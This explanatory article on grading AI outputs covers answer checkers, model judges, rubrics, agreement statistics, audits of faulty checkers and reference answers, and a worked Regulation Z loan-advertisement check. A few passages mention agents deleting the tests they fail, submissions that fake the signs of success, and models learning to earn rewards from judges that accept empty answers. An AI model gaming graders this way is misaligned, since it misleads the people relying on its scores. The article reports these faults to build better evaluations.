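# Grading AI outputs with code checks and with expert-reviewed rubrics

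## What graders, ground truth and rubrics are

To evaluate an AI system, a tester gives it a task, records its output and scores the result. A grader is whatever does the scoring, such as a few lines of code, a second AI model or a physician with a marking sheet. A program can usually check the output if someone can state the correct answer or a rule in advance. But much of the work people now give AI systems, such as writing a legal memo or a research report, can be done well in many ways. For this work, experts write a rubric, which is a list of what a good output should contain, and a person or a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) scores the output against it. A grade can also serve as the reward in training, the number that the training procedure adjusts a model to increase. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes developers using both answer checks and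 rubric scores as rewards.

### The basic terms

Much of the vocabulary for grading AI outputs appears in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It covers the testing of agents, which are AI systems that use tools and act over many steps. The guide defines a task as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, and a grader as logic that scores some aspect of the performance. One task can have several graders. The output is whatever the system leaves behind to grade, which for a chatbot is text. For an agent, the guide distinguishes the transcript, which is the full record of messages and actions, from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. For example, when an agent is asked to book a flight, its transcript may end with a statement that the flight has been booked, but the outcome is whether the database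 contains a reservation.

Ground truth is a correct result that someone has established independently of the output being graded. A reference answer is the stored copy of that result, which a grader compares with the output. OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation for grading tools that the company is now withdrawing, describes the usual setup. Each row of a dataset contains a question and a reference answer, and the grader compares the model's answer with the reference and returns a number from 0 to 1. A reference answer can differ from the ground truth if it was stored incorrectly or if the facts have since changed.

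Reference answers can also be long. *GPBam* (2026), a test built on German public law exams, pairs each case with a specimen solution, and a language model rates how well a generated essay agrees with it in accuracy, completeness and legal argument. The specimen is presumably one of several possible good essays, so it is a looser standard than a numerical answer.

The word "rubric" comes from educational measurement. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics used with language models, defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing outputs. The criteria are written in plain language, their relation to one another is stated, each is an independent unit, and a grader can judge each one separately and reproducibly. The survey also distinguishes three levels of detail. A holistic rubric gives one overall mark,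 such as 1 to 6 for an essay. An analytic rubric gives separate marks for separate dimensions, such as argument and use of evidence. An atomic rubric states every criterion so that it is either met or not met, for example "the reply gives the maximum daily dose". Many rubrics also weight their criteria, so that a missing dose lowers the score more than a clumsy sentence does.

A model judge is a language model that decides whether an output meets a criterion or matches a reference answer. The terms for such models vary. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI bodies, uses "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for "large language model") and "autograder" as synonyms. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (2026), by Dev, Paskov and colleagues at the research organisation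 RAND, uses "judge" only for models that give yes-or-no verdicts or choose between two responses, and "autograder" for models that place one response on a scale. In early 2026, the American standards institute NIST asked the public which terms the field should standardise, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

### Code, model and human graders

Anthropic's guide sorts graders into three kinds and lists the strengths and weaknesses of each.

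| Grader | Typical methods | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Matching strings, running tests, analysing source code without running it, checking the end state | Fast, cheap, objective, reproducible, easy to debug; verifies specific conditions | Brittle when a valid output departs from the expected pattern; lacks nuance; limited on some subjective tasks |
| Model | Scoring against a rubric, comparing two outputs, comparing an output with a reference, pooling several judges | Flexible and scalable; captures nuance; handles open-ended tasks and free-form output | Non-deterministic; costs more than code; needs calibration against human graders |
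| Human | Expert review, crowdsourced judgment, spot checks | "Gold standard" quality; matches the judgment of expert users; serves to calibrate model graders | Expensive and slow; often requires access to experts at scale |

Some of these entries need qualifying. A reproducible code grader makes the same mistakes every time it grades the same output. A model judge can be more or less deterministic. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) reports running a judge with random sampling switched off, on fixed hardware and software, and calls the judge's output "(almost) deterministic". The International Network notes that some variation in model outputs persists even with sampling off, for instance because of how a provider batches requests. Dev and colleagues agree that expert graders are the current gold standard, but add that human graders also make errors, so their labels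 call for caution.

### Two separate questions

Whether a correct result exists is a separate question from who or what applies the standard, so code doesn't have to be paired with correct answers, or model judges with rubrics.

In *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test made of very difficult academic questions, the ground truth is a definite answer to each question, and the grader is a language model. *Eigen-Agent* (2025) reproduces the grading instructions. The judge receives the question, the response and the stored correct answer. It extracts the final answer from the response and decides whether the two answers match, allowing a small margin on numbers. The judge must not solve the problem itself or argue for another answer. The stored answer determines what is correct, and the model is used only to recognize the same answer in different forms, such as "one half" and "0.5", which a string comparison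 does badly.

*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* used four graders: exact string matching, a program that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions, a model judge given the correct answer, and test cases run against the generated code. All four applied a standard fixed in advance.

A rubric also isn't tied to a particular grader. Two or three trained experts can apply a six-point scale to a school essay, as they did for one of the datasets that Dev and colleagues used, and a model can apply the same scale. Code can check some criteria, such as a word limit. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) shows formally that a correct-answer check is a rubric with a single criterion. In general, a rubric has k criteria, each with a weight w. If k = 1, w = 1 and the only criterion is a function match(y, ŷ) that returns 1 when the output ŷ agrees with the known answer y and 0 when it does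 not, the rubric score is the result of an ordinary correct-answer check. In practice, the two differ in where the criteria come from and how much interpretation each criterion requires.

### Four degrees of checkability

Some tasks have one correct answer. Anthropic gives the example "What was Company X's Q3 revenue?", where comparison with a stored figure is enough.

Other tasks have many correct answers that share a property that code can check. If a user asks for a product description of under 100 words, good replies may have no phrases in common, but a program can count the words in each. IFEval, a widely used test of whether models follow instructions, contains about 540 instructions built from 25 types of constraint, such as length, capitalisation and format. The newer IFBench has 58 types with a checking function for them, according to *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better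 LLM Instruction Following* (2026). *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), which introduced IFBench, acknowledges that many constraints set by real users have no easily verifiable ground truth, and that the checkable ones can look contrived.

Code often has to be run to tell whether it is correct. Two fixes for the same bug can both be right without sharing a line of code. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real problem reports in Python projects, therefore runs each project's test suite. A fix passes only if it makes the failing tests pass and breaks none of the others.

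Only a competent reader can judge some qualities. Whether a market scan is comprehensive, for example, depends on what the client needs it for, and experts may disagree. *VerIF* (2025) found a similar division within single instructions, where code checked length, format and keywords more accurately and a model judge was better at checking style and content.

These degrees apply to individual criteria more than to whole fields. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, use an academic paper as an example. In their scheme, a program can check whether the experiments reproduce, a written rubric can cover whether the paper compares its method with appropriate baselines, and neither can capture elegant presentation. They trained three models to predict which texts people had voted for, accepted or given prizes to. The first used only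 programs, the second added written criteria, and the third also learned directly from the texts. The third did best in all seven domains, including mathematics and software. This means that even in a "verifiable" field, a passed check leaves some of what readers value unmeasured. It does not mean that code cannot check a proof, because the models predicted people's preferences, which in mathematics included such things as votes on an answer and prizes.

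Doing the hard part of the grading beforehand can make a task's outputs easier to check. The AI researcher Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that checking an answer to a competition problem is trivial with the answer key, and that checking code for errors is tedious until someone has written test cases with ample coverage. Fact-checking an essay has no such shortcut and may take longer than writing it.

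### False accepts and false rejects

A grader can err in two directions. It makes a false accept when it passes an output that is wrong, and a false reject when it fails one that is right. Suppose a tester has 100 outputs, of which 60 are right and 40 wrong, and runs a grader on them:

| | Output is right | Output is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes it | 54 | 8 (false accepts) | 62 |
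| Grader fails it | 6 (false rejects) | 32 | 38 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The false reject rate is 6 out of 60, or 10 per cent, and the false accept rate is 8 out of 40, or 20 per cent. The grader's pass rate is 62 per cent, close to the true rate of 60 per cent, even though 14 of its 100 verdicts are wrong, because the false accepts and false rejects nearly cancel out.

How much a pass can be trusted depends on the share of outputs that are right, as well as on the grader's error rates. If only 10 of the 100 outputs are right and the two error rates stay the same, the grader passes 9 right outputs and 18 wrong ones, so two thirds of its passes are mistakes.

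In a typical false reject from Anthropic's guide, a rigid grader penalised the answer "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". The reviewer instructions for *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) warned of the same fault in exact matching. False accepts can occur when a test covers too little, or when an agent deletes the part it fails.

To count both errors, a tester needs outputs whose correct verdicts are known before grading. *VerifierBench* (2026) builds such a collection for agent tasks by deliberately changing solutions. Some changes alter only the presentation or method and leave a correct solution correct, so a grader that fails one of these has made a false reject. Other changes produce partial solutions, near misses, or attacks that fake the signs of success. A grader that passes any of these has made a false accept.

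### Agreement, reliability and validity

Often nobody knows for certain which outputs are right, so the best available check on a grader is to compare it with another. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of outputs on which the two give the same verdict. *OpenComputer* (2026), which tests agents that operate ordinary software, compared two automatic graders with human annotators on 120 completed tasks. A coded check of the software's state matched the human verdict on 113 tasks (94 per cent), and a model judge matched it on 95 (79 per cent).

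Raw agreement can flatter a grader, because two graders will coincide some of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each grader kept its own pass rate but assigned verdicts at random. If the columns of the table above are an expert's verdicts, the grader and the expert agree on 54 + 32 = 86 of the 100 outputs, so p_o = 0.86. The expert passes 60 per cent and the grader 62 per cent, so by chance both would pass an output with probability 0.60 × 0.62 = 0.372 and both would fail it with probability 0.40 × 0.38 = 0.152. The sum of these is p_e = 0.524, so κ = (0.86 − 0.524) / (1 − 0.524) ≈ 0.71.

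A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters most when nearly all outputs deserve the same verdict. If an expert passes 90 outputs out of 100, a program that passes everything agrees with the expert 90 per cent of the time, but its kappa is 0. One common scale labels values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but its cut-offs are a convention not based on evidence. Kappa also shifts with the mix of passes and fails, even when the graders are equally careful.

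Kappa between two graders measures reliability, the consistency of a score across graders or repeated runs. Anthropic applies the idea to tasks, saying that two domain experts working independently would reach the same verdict on a good task. Validity is how well a score measures the quality it is meant to measure. A program that grades essays by counting their words is perfectly reliable but almost useless as a measure of argument. The International Network warns that automating grading creates pressure to measure whatever machines can score easily, at the expense of what the evaluator wanted to know, and advises checking automatic scores against human judgments on a representative sample.

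That check is only as reliable as the human judgments it uses. Dev and colleagues used the average of three doctoral-level experts' marks as ground truth for one biology test, and a single expert's mark for another. When a grader's mark differs from a single expert's, the expert may be wrong.

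## Comparing an answer with a known correct one

An answer checker is a programmatic grader that compares the final answer in a response with a reference answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic graders, describes answer checkers as working in three steps. The checker extracts the final answer from the response, normalises it (rewrites it in a standard form) and tests whether the result is equivalent to the reference, and each step can fail separately.

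### Extraction and normalisation

A response to a mathematics problem can run to several pages and contain dozens of numbers, so testers usually tell the model to mark its final answer, for instance by putting it in a box in LaTeX, the typesetting language for formulas. The checker then reads only the marked answer.

Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, measured how much this matters by writing deliberately faulty checkers and testing them on made-up responses to arithmetic tasks. A checker that took the first number it found accepted 100 of 120 wrong responses. Requiring a marked final answer cut the false accepts to 28, and a tighter numeric comparison removed the rest. Ray also tested Math-Verify, a widely used open-source checker from Hugging Face, which accepted all ten responses that mentioned the right value in prose without marking it as the final answer. Those ten count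 as errors under Ray's standard, which required a marked answer, but might not under another tester's instructions.

If a grader accepts only answers written in a box, a model that solves the problem but leaves out the box scores zero. Gupta and Joshi report that the choice of extraction method alone can shift scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

Normalisation removes differences that shouldn't count, such as spaces, currency signs and alternative ways of typing the same formula. For example, the program Math-Verify repairs malformed roots and fractions, splits equations and converts percentages, according to its description on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

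Careless normalisation can make a checker reject a correct answer. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) reports an example from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests. The published checker for its tax questions deletes every full stop before it reads the number. In one case the reference was $259,487 and a model answered $259,487.13. The checker read the answer as 25,948,713 and rejected it. When Xiao and Cai regraded the same responses from three current models with the decimal point left in place, the number accepted rose from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 83 and 87, so the original scores mostly reflected whether the models had written out the cents.

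### String, numeric and symbolic comparison

Once it has a clean answer, a checker can compare it with the reference as a string of characters, as a number or as a mathematical expression. Suppose the question is "What is the probability that a fair coin lands heads?", the reference is "1/2", and three models answer "1/2", "0.5" and "50%". All three are right. Now suppose three checkers grade them:

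- The string checker removes spaces and compares the characters.
- The numeric checker deletes symbols such as "%", turns fractions and decimals into numbers, and allows a tiny difference.
- The symbolic checker turns each answer into an expression, divides percentages by 100, subtracts the reference and accepts if the difference simplifies to zero.

| Answer | String checker | Numeric checker | Symbolic checker |
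|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Accepts | Accepts (0.5 = 0.5) | Accepts (1/2 − 1/2 = 0) |
| 0.5 | Rejects | Accepts (0.5 = 0.5) | Accepts (1/2 − 1/2 = 0) |
| 50% | Rejects | Rejects (50 ≠ 0.5) | Accepts (50/100 − 1/2 = 0) |

The symbolic checker looks best here, but the numeric checker does better if the task changes slightly. If the question asks "What percentage of tosses land heads?" and the reference is "50", the symbolic checker turns "50%" into 1/2 and rejects it, while the numeric checker deletes the sign and accepts it. A checker that allowed both readings would also accept "0.5", which here means half a per cent. The tester has to decide what a percentage means in each task, and telling the model which form to use helps.

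Checkers differ in how they handle percent signs. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) gave three checker configurations 20 answers with a percent sign. One configuration accepted all of them, and the other two accepted none. HKUST NLP's *(Math) Evalution*, the documentation for another checker, lists percentage comparison as an option that is on by default, so that 99% can match 0.99.

Many programs try several comparisons in turn. Math-Verify first compares the strings, then checks whether the expressions differ only in order (a + b and b + a). For numbers, it also checks whether they are equal within a set precision and tries simplifying their difference. The same code can give different results on different computers. A grading function in PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, compares answers symbolically if Math-Verify is installed and otherwise compares plain strings, so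 "0.5" could match "1/2" on one computer but not on another. The order of the inputs can also matter. CAMEL-AI's *Source code for camel.verifiers.math_verifier* includes a warning to pass the reference to Math-Verify first and the response second.

### Absolute and relative tolerance

Numeric comparison needs a tolerance because computers round and people do too. For an answer a, a reference r and a tolerance t, the two usual rules are:

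- absolute tolerance: accept if |a − r| ≤ t
- relative tolerance: accept if |a − r| ≤ t × |r|

An absolute tolerance of 0.01 allows an error of one cent on a bill of any size, but it is useless for very small quantities, because it would accept 0.009 when the correct answer is 0.001. A relative tolerance grows with the reference, which suits measurements but not counts. With t = 0.0001, the permitted difference for a reference of 9,999 is 0.9999, so the checker rejects an answer that is off by one. For a reference of 10,000 the permitted difference is 1, so the checker accepts 10,001. For a reference of one million, it accepts anything within 100.

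Xin found this fault in a checker with that tolerance. The checker wrongly accepted 16 per cent of 1,287 off-by-one answers, rejecting every one when the reference was below 10,000 and accepting every one from 10,000 upwards. A smaller tolerance only raises this threshold, so whole-number counts need exact comparison. HKUST NLP's default relative tolerance, for example, is one part in a billion, which by the same arithmetic would accept an off-by-one answer once the reference reaches a billion.

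Relative tolerance also fails when the reference r is zero, because the allowed error, t × |r|, is then zero and even a rounding error is marked wrong. LegalBench's tax checker accepts an amount p if |p/(r + 0.1) − 1| < 0.1, where the added 0.1 presumably prevents division by zero. But when r = 0, this formula accepts only amounts between 0.09 and 0.11, so it would pass ten cents and fail the correct answer of zero. Xiao and Cai corrected this too, and each model got credit for the four questions whose reference was zero. The same rule is very lenient for large amounts. On the tax bill of $259,487, it accepts an error of nearly $26,000.

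It is better to set tolerances by type of question. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, did this for questions about published measurements of solar cells. They required exact matches for counts and allowed 5 per cent for medians. For values looked up in a single paper, they allowed 1 per cent, with a minimum tolerance of 0.05 percentage points so that the margin wasn't too tight for small values. For trends, the direction had to be right and the size within 25 per cent. In tax and lending, the law sometimes fixes the tolerance (see the next section).

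### How often rule-based checkers are wrong

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular checkers for mathematics. They took 1,000 problems from each of four datasets, generated two responses to each problem, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o label whether each response matched the reference answer. Two people then labelled a sample of 1,000 responses and agreed closely with GPT-4o (a kappa of 0.93). The main comparison used responses from a single model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

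Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right. Recall is the share of right answers that the checker accepts, so the false reject rate is 1 minus recall. All three checkers had a precision of about 0.99 or more on every mathematics dataset. Average recall was 0.86 for the checker that mainly matches strings and about 0.92 and 0.93 for the two that parse formulas. Recall fell to between 0.78 and 0.88 on the hardest dataset. On a set of general science questions it was between 0.35 and 0.58, so even the best checker rejected about four in ten right answers.

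Two of the wrongly rejected answers show why adding more rules has limited benefit. In one, the reference was C(n, 4), the number of ways to choose 4 things from n, and the model wrote this out as n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24. A better parser could recognize that the two are equal. In the other, the reference was π/4 and the model answered 45°. These are the same angle, but a program has to take into account that the question is about an angle to match them.

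Recall was also lower for responses from stronger models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the checkers misjudging answers to difficult problems that only strong models solve. If that is right, a rule-based checker will understate the better model's lead.

Gupta and Joshi's survey describes other studies in which checkers rejected correct answers. On 500 problems from MATH, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4 per cent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. In another study, 38.5 per cent of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. The second figure is a share of rejections, not of correct answers, so it isn't comparable with the first. It would be high for any checker applied to a model that is nearly always right.

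### An audit that needs no human labels

Huang and colleagues needed labels to know which verdicts were wrong. Xin avoided this much as VerifierBench does, by altering known answers so that the correct verdict follows from the change. If the reference is `\frac{1}{2}`, which is LaTeX for one half, then `\frac{1}{2}` followed by a full stop is also right. The method needs no expert and runs on ordinary processors:

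1. Collect reference answers. Xin used 4,990, of which 2,000 were synthetic because sets and intervals hardly occur in the existing datasets.
2. Write rules that rewrite an answer, and sort them into three classes. Some keep the meaning (adding a line break), some change it (adding one to a number), and some are acceptable only under certain conventions (adding a unit, or the words "The answer is"). Xin wrote 43 rules in 14 categories.
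3. List the categories that each checker claims to handle, and score it only on those. Publish the list, because it involves judgement.
4. Give the checker each reference together with each rewrite, in a separate process with a time limit. Xin allowed five seconds. Record whether the checker accepts, rejects or returns no verdict.
5. Count every rejected rewrite with the same meaning as a false reject, and every accepted rewrite with a different meaning as a false accept. Report the rates by category, and report separately how often the checker returned a verdict.

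The last part of step 5 matters because a checker that crashed on every wrong answer would otherwise appear to have rejected them all.

Xin collected 307,420 verdicts from four configurations. For the rewrites that keep the meaning, the results were:

| Checker | Rewrites scored | Verdict returned | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math project | 28,570 | 100% | 95.2% |
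| String, then numeric, then symbolic comparison | 31,266 | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX | 31,266 | 100% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 22,953 | 100% | 53.8% |

The second checker was right whenever it returned a verdict, so it fell short only on answers it could not process. Both versions of Math-Verify returned a verdict on every answer, and their errors came from rejecting correct ones, which requires a different fix.

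Xin concludes that the main problem is untidy text rather than difficult mathematics, because whitespace and punctuation caused 93 per cent of Math-Verify's failures when reading LaTeX. That conclusion depends on the mix of rewrites, because about half of those with the same meaning were changes to whitespace or punctuation. Math-Verify rejected 37.2 per cent of these and 37.5 per cent of the rewritten sets. The mix also helps to explain why a simple string normaliser came first. Without the synthetic references, its acceptance falls to 87.8 per cent, slightly below the second checker's 88.3.

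The range from 53.8 to 95.2 per cent also calls for caution, because each checker was scored on the categories it claims to handle and the four sets of rewrites are not identical. None of these figures is an error rate on real responses, in which stray line breaks may be rare or common. CAMEL-AI's code also has Math-Verify look for LaTeX and plain expressions together, a combination that Xin did not test. The audit does show that the configuration can change a score a great deal. Gupta and Joshi recommend that anyone publishing a score name the checker, its version and its extraction settings, and report how often it accepts wrong answers and rejects correct ones.

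It also takes little effort to find faults this way before using a checker, but the repairs need care. Deleting all full stops would fix the problem with trailing full stops but reproduce the LegalBench error, which is a good reason to include decimals among the test answers.

### When the reference answer is wrong

Xin's method depends on the reference answer being right. If it's wrong, even a perfect comparison marks correct answers wrong and accepts answers with the same mistake.

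Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists examine six physics benchmarks, each working in their own subfield. Of 308 apparent model errors, the physicists attributed 194 to a defective question or reference answer, 95 to the grader rejecting a correct answer, and 19 to the model. For four of the benchmarks, they looked only at questions on which every attempt by one strong model, GPT-5.6-Sol, had been marked wrong. This is an efficient way to find correct answers that were marked wrong, but it cannot identify wrong answers that passed or establish the share of defective questions in the benchmarks as a whole.

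Some of the defective questions left out an assumption. One asked for the energy of a magnetic system without saying which of two common conventions applied. The two give energies that differ by a factor of four, so the stored answer could be right under at most one of them. A milder problem occurs when a question has several right answers and the file holds only one. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that collected a model's answers that had been marked wrong and found that 16.4 per cent were correct. They had been marked wrong either because the file held a different right answer or because the comparison had failed.

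References calculated by a program can still be wrong. In RuleArena, a test of applying written rules, the tax questions follow a form with a line where the taxpayer must enter zero if a subtraction gives a negative result. The program that produced the references left this rule out. For one taxpayer, it carried −1,090 forward and calculated a refund of $387, when the form gives $703 owed. Xiao and Cai restored the rule, which changed 27 of the 300 references and raised the number of accepted answers for three models from 209, 241 and 195 to 224, 261 and 220. One response that had passed now failed, because its mistakes had happened to produce the old, wrong figure. Rerunning the faulty program would have reproduced all 27 errors, so references have to be checked against their original source, in this case the tax form.

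Since experts can't recheck every reference answer, several groups have looked for ways to find the suspicious ones first. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, flagged each question on which at least half of the models chose the same answer and it differed from the reference. A second automated check of about 1,000 flagged questions found the reference wrong in 23.8 per cent and right in 65.4 per cent, so the answer the models shared was usually the mistaken one.

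*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) did considerably better with a statistical method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. Using results from 114 models on seven benchmarks, it ranked the questions by how suspicious their reference answers looked, and 95 per cent of the top 200 were mislabelled. Many of the errors had been copied from older datasets into newer ones, so they remain in the copies even after the original is corrected.

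A simpler way to help prevent wrong reference answers is to have contributors write out full solutions. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a set of questions written at a workshop, required this even though the solutions played no part in the grading. In several cases, writing the solution exposed a mistake in the contributor's own answer. The organisers later re-reviewed every question that no model had solved, since these are more likely to have wrong reference answers.

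### Using a model to make the comparison

A model judge that has the reference answer can recognise 45° as π/4 without a rule for converting degrees to radians. This seems to reduce wrongful rejections. In the physics audit, 88 of the 130 apparent model errors on the two benchmarks with rule-based graders were grader errors, compared with 7 of 120 on the two whose graders included a model judge. However, the benchmarks had different questions, and the audit covered only rejected answers, so it could not detect wrong answers that the judges had accepted.

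Huang and colleagues gave several small models only the answers that Math-Verify had rejected, a sequence some developers also use. A 7-billion-parameter model not trained specifically for checking identified 59 per cent of the correct answers among them, but 21 per cent of the answers it accepted were wrong. The best model trained for checking identified 86 per cent, and 10 per cent of the answers it accepted were wrong.

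Different judges err in different directions even on the same task. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) reports a hand check of 100 verdicts on school arithmetic from each of three models, all now old. Gemma-2-27b had a false accept rate of 15 per cent and no false rejects, while GPT-4o had no false accepts and a false reject rate of 10 per cent. Every error involved units. An instruction stating whether "5" matches "5 km" might have prevented many of them.

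Han and colleagues provide the best recent measurement. They calculated the answers to 755 questions from 45,441 records of solar cells, so the correct verdicts did not depend on anyone's opinion. Six question-answering systems produced 4,530 answers, of which 20.4 per cent were right. Three judges then graded these answers, once with the reference and the tolerance rule and once with only the question and the answer:

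| Judge | Information given | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Reference and tolerance | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Question and answer only | 11.1% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | Reference and tolerance | 10.3% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | Question and answer only | 45.7% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reference and tolerance | 17.0% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Question and answer only | 58.0% | 22.4% |

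With the reference, the strongest judge made fewer false rejects than any of the mathematics checkers that Huang and colleagues tested, although on different material. The two small judges were much less reliable, even with the reference. All three got much worse without it. Giving Claude Opus 5.5 passages from the relevant papers hardly helped (8.9 per cent false accepts and 33.2 per cent false rejects), since a few passages cannot confirm a median taken over hundreds of studies. Its grades still gave an overall accuracy of 20.8 per cent, almost exactly the true figure, because the false accepts and false rejects cancelled out.

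A model judge can also accept text that contains no answer at all, which a string or numeric comparison would not do. Huang and colleagues replaced answers with empty symbols such as a single bracket, and one small mathematics model accepted 44.4 per cent of them. A general model with 72 billion parameters accepted only 0.4 per cent, but the mathematics version of the same model accepted 18.9 per cent, so size was not a dependable protection. Two models trained to give a verdict without any reasoning accepted 0.2 per cent. Few responses in an ordinary test look like this, but the weakness matters far more in training, where a model can learn to produce whatever earns a reward (discussed in a later section on choosing graders).

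## Checking rules, calculations and required disclosures in code

An answer checker needs a stored answer for every question. Nobody can store the right wording of a loan advertisement in advance, but the law requires some of its content, and a program can calculate the correct figures. The grader therefore uses a rule and the facts of the loan as the ground truth, and calculates the correct result for each new output.

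### From a written rule to a check

To turn a rule into code, a developer has to find what triggers it, the facts it depends on, the result it requires and its exceptions. The American rules on advertising credit, in Regulation Z, are a good example. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes the regulation with an official commentary. *§ 1026.24 Advertising* covers loans for a fixed sum rather than credit cards and other revolving credit.

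It applies mainly when an advertisement states any of four terms: the size of a down payment, the number of payments or the repayment period, the amount of a payment, or the amount of a finance charge (the cost of the credit in dollars). Such an advertisement must also state any down payment, the terms of repayment over the whole loan, and the annual percentage rate (APR), which is the cost of the credit, including certain fees, expressed as a yearly rate. If the APR can rise later, the advertisement must state that too.

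According to the commentary, "30-year mortgage" is a trigger, but "take years to repay" isn't, because it gives no period. A phrase can also be a trigger without stating the figure. "80 percent financing available" counts because it implies a 20 percent down payment, but a program that searches for the words "down payment" would miss it.

Some of the facts aren't in the advertisement. Only the lender's records show whether the rate can rise. An exception may also depend on where the advertisement will run. For example, a radio or television advertisement can state the APR and a toll-free number instead of the full terms.

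### A loan advertisement, worked through

Suppose a lender asks an AI system to advertise a $20,000 loan over 36 months at a fixed 9% interest rate. The loan is not secured on a home, and the borrower pays a $400 loan fee upfront. The system writes, "Borrow $20,000 over 36 months at just 9% APR."

The monthly payment follows from the standard formula for equal instalments, where P is the amount borrowed, r the monthly interest rate and n the number of payments:

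M = P × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n) = 20,000 × 0.0075 / (1 − 1.0075^−36) ≈ $635.99

The APR is higher than 9% because the borrower makes payments on $20,000 but, after the fee, has the use of only $19,600. It is 12 times the monthly rate i at which the 36 payments are worth exactly what the borrower received:

19,600 = 635.99/(1 + i) + 635.99/(1 + i)² + … + 635.99/(1 + i)³⁶

No formula gives i directly, so a program finds it by trial and error. At 0.75% a month (9% a year), the payments are worth about $20,000, which is too much, so the rate must be higher. The program arrives at about 0.8655% a month, or an APR of 10.39%.

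An APR is legally accurate if it is within one eighth of a percentage point of the true rate, according to *§ 1026.22 Determination of annual percentage rate* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. For this loan, anything from about 10.26% to 10.51% passes, and 9% is too low by 1.39 points. The tolerance is a quarter of a point for irregular loans, such as those paid out in several stages. A slightly different final payment, which rounding often causes, doesn't make a loan irregular.

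Four short checks cover the advertisement. In the pseudocode below, `ad` holds the terms found in the text and `loan` holds the lender's records.

```
required_terms(ad, loan):
    if ad gives no down payment, number of payments, repayment
       period, payment amount or finance charge amount:
        return NOT APPLICABLE
    if ad lacks the full repayment terms or an APR: return FAIL
    if loan needs a down payment and ad omits it: return FAIL
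    if loan's APR can rise and ad does not mention it: return FAIL
    return PASS

rate_label(ad, loan):
    if ad gives no rate: return NOT APPLICABLE
    if ad labels no rate "APR" or "annual percentage rate": return FAIL
    for each other rate in ad:
        if it is not the interest rate on the unpaid balance: return FAIL
    return PASS

payment_correct(ad, loan):
    if ad gives no payment amount: return NOT APPLICABLE
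    r = loan.yearly_interest / 12
    payment = loan.amount * r / (1 - (1 + r)^(-loan.months))
    return PASS if ad.payment equals payment to the cent, else FAIL

apr_correct(ad, loan):
    if ad gives no APR: return NOT APPLICABLE
    received = loan.amount - loan.prepaid_finance_charge
    low = 0, high = 1
    repeat 50 times:
        i = (low + high) / 2
        value = sum of loan.payment / (1 + i)^k, for k = 1 to loan.months
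        if value > received: low = i
        else: high = i
    tolerance = 0.25 if loan is irregular, else 0.125
    return PASS if |ad.apr - 1200 * i| <= tolerance, else FAIL
```

The second check implements another part of § 1026.24, which requires an advertisement that gives any rate to give it as an APR. It may also show the plain interest rate, so a program can't simply reject every mention of 9%. The fault in the AI system's text is that it calls the 9% an APR. Here are the verdicts on that text and on three alternatives:

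| Advertisement | Required terms | Rate label | Payment | APR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Borrow $20,000 over 36 months at just 9% APR." | Fail (no payment amount) | Pass | Not applicable | Fail |
| "Borrow $20,000 at 9% interest." | Not applicable | Fail | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| "Monthly payments to suit your needs. 10.4% APR." | Not applicable | Pass | Not applicable | Pass |
| "Borrow $20,000: 36 monthly payments of $635.99. 10.39% APR (9% interest plus a $400 loan fee)." | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

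Recording "not applicable" separately from "pass" is worthwhile. If a system avoids every triggering term, a grader that counts untriggered rules as passes will report perfect compliance without having tested anything.

The arithmetic is easy, and most of the risk lies in the facts that go into it, including whether the $400 fee counts as part of the finance charge. The eCFR's *§ 1026.4 Finance charge* includes loan fees but excludes an application fee that the lender charges to everyone who applies, whether or not they get the loan. If the $400 were such a fee, the APR would be 9% and the system's original figure would be right. The code has to take the type of fee from the lender because the advertisement's wording is the same in both cases.

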